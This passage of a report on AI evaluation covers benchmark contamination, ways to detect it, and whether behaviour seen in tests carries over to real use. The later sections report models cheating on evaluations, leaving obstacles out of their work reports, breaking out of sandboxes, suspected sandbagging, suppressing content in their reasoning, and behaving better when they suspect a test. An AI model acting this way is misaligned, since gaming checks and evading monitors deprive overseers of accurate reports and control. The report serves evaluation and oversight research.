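Earlier in the year, Anthropic had described how Claude was asked to resolve the same hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a new related result. Chandra and colleagues note in their introduction that AI agents also solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

These proofs show that language models can help produce mathematics that was not in their training data, but not all of them show what a model can do alone. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Reports of solved problems also leave out most failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

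Some apparently open problems may already have a solution that nobody noticed. *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025), an article in the Taiwanese science magazine 科學人, describes an AI system's proof of a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and that had been open for nearly 30 years. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, said the proof was fairly short and easy and might have been in the training data. That explanation is plausible for a short proof of an obscure problem, but not for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had pursued for more than 160 years.

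The proofs show that models can do more than repeat what they have seen, but they don't show that any particular benchmark score reflects ability. A model can be capable of original mathematics and still score several points higher on a programming test because it has seen the answers.

### What outsiders can check

Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have tried to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on the test material, which is called membership inference. One method gives the model a benchmark's name and the start of an item, then checks whether it continues with the exact text. Another looks at the probabilities the model assigns to the words of an item, because a text it was trained on should contain fewer words with low probabilities.

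A third method uses the order of the questions. If a model has never seen a benchmark, it should have no preference for the published order over a random one. A tester can measure the probability that the model assigns to the published order and to *k* random orders. The chance that the published order comes out on top by luck is

1/(*k* + 1)

With 99 random orders, this is 1%. The calculation assumes that the published order is arbitrary, so it would mislead if the questions ran from easy to hard.

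Zhang and colleagues consider all these methods quite limited. The methods may miss a text that appeared only a few times in training, and a developer can fine-tune a model not to reveal what it has memorised. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that methods that look for exact text are also unlikely to detect semantic duplicates. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the test material, although a positive result, like OpenAI's recovery of the SWE-bench fixes, can be convincing.

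Searching the corpus is more reliable, but outsiders can do this only for open-data models. Zhang and colleagues therefore want developers to report the overlap between training and test data with each score they publish, much as statisticians report confidence intervals. Their 2024 survey found usable information for nine models. Four had open training data, and five had developers who published an analysis of overlap or described how they had filtered it out. Such reports would help most if they covered semantic duplicates. A developer who relied on word filters could honestly report almost no overlap for a benchmark like MBPP, even if every item had a semantic duplicate in the training data. Disclosure laws in California and the European Union have so far produced little information about overlap.

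*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers can conclude when a company reveals only a model's answers, and what they can conclude when its weights are available.

| What the researcher wants to establish | Closed product | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Some system can do the task | Enough | Enough |
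| How well a model does on a test | Only in principle | Enough |
| Which of two models does better | Only in principle | Enough |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its outputs | Only in principle | Enough |
| How its internal computation works | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

Closed products cause three problems. The company may change the model without notice. For example, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. The company may also withdraw the version that researchers tested. Second, the product may include hidden instructions, filters or web search, so researchers can't tell how much of a result comes from the language model. Third, most closed products don't reveal the probabilities that many tests require, including some tests for exposure.

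These problems do not affect the Riemann proof, because anyone can check it without knowing how Claude works. They are much more likely to undermine a claim that one closed model is better at programming than another. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use models with downloadable weights whenever possible. This is good advice for studying why models succeed, but less practical for finding out what the strongest systems can do, since many of those are closed. A company choosing between two products may also not care which component produced the better result.

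Even when researchers can download a model's weights, they may not know whether its training data included the test. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that such unknown overlap can distort results, and they recommend using models with open data and training code where possible.

### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to remove every exact and semantic duplicate of a benchmark from an open corpus and train a model on the rest. A comparison model would train on the same corpus with an equal amount of similar but unrelated text removed instead. Both models would take the benchmark, a good control test and a set of new questions. If exposure explains most of the score, removing the duplicates should lower the benchmark score much more than the other two. If all three scores fall together, the model had learned a more general skill from the duplicates. Spiesberger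 and colleagues say that nobody has yet strictly separated training and test data for a large language model and checked the separation against an open corpus.

Researchers can't run this experiment on a closed model, but they can compare its progress on public and new questions of the same kind:

extra gain from exposure ≈ (rise on public questions) − (rise on new questions)

Suppose a developer's older model scores 60% on the public questions and 55% on the new ones, and its next model scores 80% and 70%. Scores rose by 20 points on the public questions and 15 on the new ones, which suggests that 5 points of the public gain came from exposure. For this inference to hold, the new questions must stay private until both models have taken the test, and the same improvement in ability must raise scores on both sets equally. A set on which the older model already scores close to the maximum,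 for example, would show a smaller rise whatever the cause.

The estimate also needs many questions. With 500 in each set and scores around 70%, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, too large to distinguish a 5-point effect from chance. With 5,000 questions in each set, the estimate's standard error falls to about 1.3 points. Writing that many good new questions would be expensive, but developers could share the cost if a trusted outside group had early access to several models and tested them all on the same private set.

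## Does behaviour in a test carry over to ordinary use?

A high score on private questions is good evidence of ability, but someone who deploys a model also wants to know what it will do for its users. Some testers think sound results on fresh tasks predict this fairly well. Others doubt it because test tasks tend to be shorter, better described and easier to mark than real work. A model may also act differently when a task looks like a test, and more realistic tasks address this problem only if the model can't distinguish them from ordinary use.

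### Tests closer to real work

Even when a change passes the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified, the project's maintainer might reject it because it is untidy or could break something else. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that measures whether the maintainer would accept the change into the project ("merge" it). Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading in a later version. An agent gets a copy of a project and one reported problem, and works on it alone. Graders then run tests that the agent hasn't seen and apply a rubric written by a maintainer, which covers correctness, damage to existing features, tidiness and the project's conventions.

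Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026. That was the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February. FrontierCode's stricter standard may explain part of the difference, but its problems are also harder, so comparing the two scores doesn't measure how often a maintainer would reject working code. A tester could measure that by grading the same code changes under both standards.

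General scores can also hide large differences between models on particular kinds of work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, yet according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reported that Astra passed a set of legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate. A submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on that test's main measure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with several steps, Astra led by 5.5 points. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and the leaderboard for the second test excluded nine of Fable's 122 tasks because another model had stepped in.

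A business may care more about consistency than about average accuracy. Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, a model would need to be right about 91% of the time to do this (0.91^5 ≈ 0.625). A buyer who saw only an average accuracy of 91% might not expect the model to get more than a third of the questions wrong at least once in five attempts.

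The legal assignments come with a detailed brief, which many real requests don't. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi reports mostly negative feedback from Astra's users and argues that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. People who comment on a new model are self-selected, so their feedback doesn't show how common the problem is. Benchmarks could plausibly miss this weakness, though, because a tester who writes a precise task has already spelled out what they want.

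Some work is also hard to score right away. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a trial in which the newsletter's author told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the service's first issues. A reviewer can judge the plan immediately, but can't tell whether the business works until customers pay for it.

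### Passing a test by cheating

An agent that can run code may pass a test without doing the task. For example, it might write a function that returns the expected answers to the visible test cases, or edit the test file. This is a form of reward hacking, and developers may accidentally encourage it when they reward a model for passing a check. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found models exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code. The same models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, so they had not simply misunderstood what users wanted.

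In a study, the UK's AISI tested five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated in some runs. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models looked up answers online, bypassed network restrictions and probed the evaluation software. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the rate depends more on how developers train a model. When testers asked the models about their conduct, the models identified the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

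The security startup Gray Swan now publishes cheating rates for many models. The figures in the table's first column come from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The second column shows what each rate would mean over 20 independent opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Cheating rate across 25 scenarios | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 opportunities |
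|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Nearly 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Nearly 100% |

Gray Swan argues that even a low rate of cheating adds up, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. Whether it does depends on how closely ordinary work resembles the test scenarios. In real work, an opportunity to cheat may be harder to spot, or the model may face less pressure to take it. The large differences between models are probably more informative than the exact rates.

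A low rate on this test doesn't mean that a model is honest in every way. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI found in its own evaluations that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Such a report could mislead a user who relies on it, even if the model had followed every rule of the task.

Testers have several ways to catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, then compared how well cheating was caught by hidden tests, a language model that judged the code, and a check for edited test files. The language model detected clear cases very well, and the hidden tests added little. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) links tasks into chains to imitate longer work and includes possible shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step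 or inferring the answer from information stored near the task. Testers can also look for loopholes before running a test, which NIST considers increasingly necessary as models get better at solving problems.

### Detecting whether a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. In 2025 Apollo Research showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 a transcript of a real evaluation and asked it to guess the purpose of the conversation. The model almost always identified the conversation as a test of alignment, meaning whether a model's goals and conduct match what people intend.

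Such a result is informative only when compared with the model's guesses about ordinary conversations. Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 test transcripts as tests, but also gives that label to 60 of 100 ordinary ones. Its overall accuracy is only 67.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Asking the model whether a transcript is a test may also prompt a suspicion it would not otherwise have had, so a correct guess doesn't show that it suspected anything during the test.

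A second method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) states that in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

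Counting such remarks can overstate or understate how often a model suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more of them than for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise more to extra refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. A model can also suspect a test without saying so.

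Researchers look for unspoken suspicion by examining a model's internal activity. They can train a probe to recognise patterns that accompany thoughts about being tested. Anthropic used tools of this kind on coding tasks from the training of its June 2026 models, choosing tasks with a high risk that a model would exploit the grader. Digital Applied (2026) reports that about 24% of these training episodes contained signs that the model was aware of being graded, and the model almost never mentioned it. Because the tasks were chosen for their high risk, the figure is a poor guide to how often the models have such thoughts elsewhere. Probes can also respond to something else that happens to accompany a test, as the blue team found with signs of deception in the sandbagging exercise.

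### What written reasoning leaves out

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Without written working, the earlier models AISI tested could solve only maths problems that would take a strong student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning could miss much of what led to such an answer.

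Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring models' reasoning useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

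In studies of evaluation awareness, the absence of any remark about a test is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the model didn't suspect one. If models remark on tests less often, the tests may have become more realistic, or the models may have stopped writing down their suspicions. Researchers need experiments or measurements of the model's internals to tell these explanations apart.

### Changing what the model believes

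Researchers can test whether a model's suspicion of being observed affects its behaviour by varying that suspicion while keeping the task the same. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, though this doesn't necessarily mean that their actions changed.

Testers more often want to reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They can make scenarios more realistic, as Anthropic did in Petri 2.0, but this also changes the scenarios in other ways. If a model misbehaves more in the new version, the tester has to work out whether the cause was lower suspicion or a stronger incentive to misbehave.

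Anthropic's researchers have also found the internal patterns that represent awareness of a test and suppressed them, as Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. The comparison is cleaner because the prompt and the task stay the same. If misconduct becomes more common, the earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

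Suppression could also damage the model in ways unrelated to awareness. A good control would suppress unrelated patterns by the same amount and check whether behaviour changes as much. Unchanged behaviour under suppression is reassuring only if the researchers also show that they removed the model's suspicion. A probe reading near zero may not be enough to show this, because the model could represent the same belief in another way.

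### Does awareness make much difference?

Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested has little effect on its work. According to Digital Applied, awareness in the coding episodes changed how the models presented their code, for example with added hedges and emphasis on their own transparency, but did not change the code. This evidence covers only one kind of task, in which an automatic grader rewards working code whatever the model suspects. A model has much more room to change its behaviour when the test is about whether to deceive someone.

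In tests of whether models would break out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also voiced more suspicion that it was being tested, so the improvement could come from better detection of tests. But Claude Opus 5.5 voiced less suspicion and had a similar rate of 3.3%. Suspicion therefore doesn't seem necessary for a low rate, although the models differ in other ways and Opus may have had suspicions it didn't voice.

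The evidence on the other side concerns more extreme scenarios. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests and would then "generally behave unusually well" (quoted in Tangermann, *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*). For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail people, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. It explained that the model had often recognised these tests, so the results might not represent its behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

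Awareness of being tested could also distort measurements of a model's ability. Outside evaluators disagreed about how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved at biology, and thezvi suspects that the model detected some of the tests and deliberately underperformed on them (sandbagging). Differences between the tests could explain the disagreement just as well.

If a model behaves well because a conversation looks like a test to it, that behaviour should carry over to ordinary use only if real conversations look like tests about as often as actual tests do. A defender of testing might argue that they do, but Anthropic expects refusals based on suspicion of a test to be rare in deployment, which suggests that ordinary requests don't usually look like the extreme scenarios in its tests.

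A model's awareness that it is being tested is therefore a minor concern when the test checks whether code runs, but a serious one when the model behaves well in a dramatic test of character. Many tests fall between these two, such as whether an agent reports its mistakes in routine office work. For those, the evidence doesn't yet justify either dismissing the concern or distrusting the tests in general.

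### Measuring tendencies apart from abilities

A tester who knew a model's tendencies could try to predict its behaviour in situations that no test had covered. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted item response theory for this purpose. Since a tendency can be too weak or too strong, they give each item an ideal band with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*:

P(success) = *A* × 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *l*))) × 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*u* − *θ*)))

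Here *θ* is the strength of the model's tendency, *a* sets how sharply success falls near the limits, and *A* scales the probability to 1 in the middle of the band. In their example of the certain $10 and the two gambles, the band for caution runs from −3 to 1. With *a* at 1.65, a model at −1, the middle of the band, always picks the best option. The probability of picking it falls to 54% at either limit and 17% one unit beyond.

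The researchers studied four tendencies: favouring red over blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For each, they wrote about 250 easy questions, so that failures would reflect the tendency more than a lack of ability. A language model rated each question's band using rubrics like those of Zhou and colleagues. The researchers then used prompts to push twelve models towards one extreme or the other. In most cases, the measured tendency had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the prompted one. Some models had strong tendencies even without such a prompt. Llama 3.2, for example, scored −2.79 for caution, which means it was very inclined to take risks.

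They also tested whether ratings of three of these tendencies, leaving out colour preference, helped to predict success on six existing benchmarks. On benchmarks new to the predictor, adding these ratings to ability ratings raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average, which means that the predictor correctly ranked about two more success-failure pairs in every hundred. The AUROC rose for 10 of 12 models. On benchmarks the predictor had seen, the gain was close to zero and could easily be due to chance.

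This is a small but real improvement, and it supports measuring tendencies separately. It is much weaker evidence about how models behave in deployment, because the tests mostly consisted of short questions. Choosing a cautious option in a quiz has no consequences for a model, and the same model might act differently as an agent with a budget and a deadline. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which they leave for later work. Evaluation awareness could also affect these measurements, particularly for tendencies such as dishonesty that a model has learned to avoid showing.

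### Evidence from real use

A developer could check how well tests predict a model's behaviour in ordinary use by having the same version of the model repeat real tasks in a test environment. The developer would choose the tasks at random, with users' permission, and remove personal details. Reviewers who didn't know which results came from real use would mark both sets for errors, cheating and misleading reports. If the model behaved worse in real use, the developer could repeat the tests with better copies of the real tools and files to see whether the difference came from the test environment or from the model recognising that it was being tested.

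The comparison would need many tasks if misconduct is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting misconduct rising from 1% of tasks in tests to 2% in use, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 2,300 independent tasks from each setting. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 from each. The developer would need automated monitors to check that many, and the monitors would undercount misconduct in real use if models hid it better there.

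Known incidents can't replace such a comparison. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points to recent cases, including one in its own testing, where agents did not behave as intended. These cases show that the problem exists, but nobody can work out how often it occurs without knowing how many similar tasks went as intended and how many incidents went unnoticed.

Coding allows a simpler check, because maintainers already decide whether to accept AI-written changes, and project histories show which changes someone later undid. If models with higher FrontierCode scores also had more of their changes accepted and fewer undone on comparable tasks, the benchmark would be a good guide to this kind of work. Developers could make the check stricter by using their test results to publish a forecast of both rates before release, then reporting the actual rates a few months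 later.
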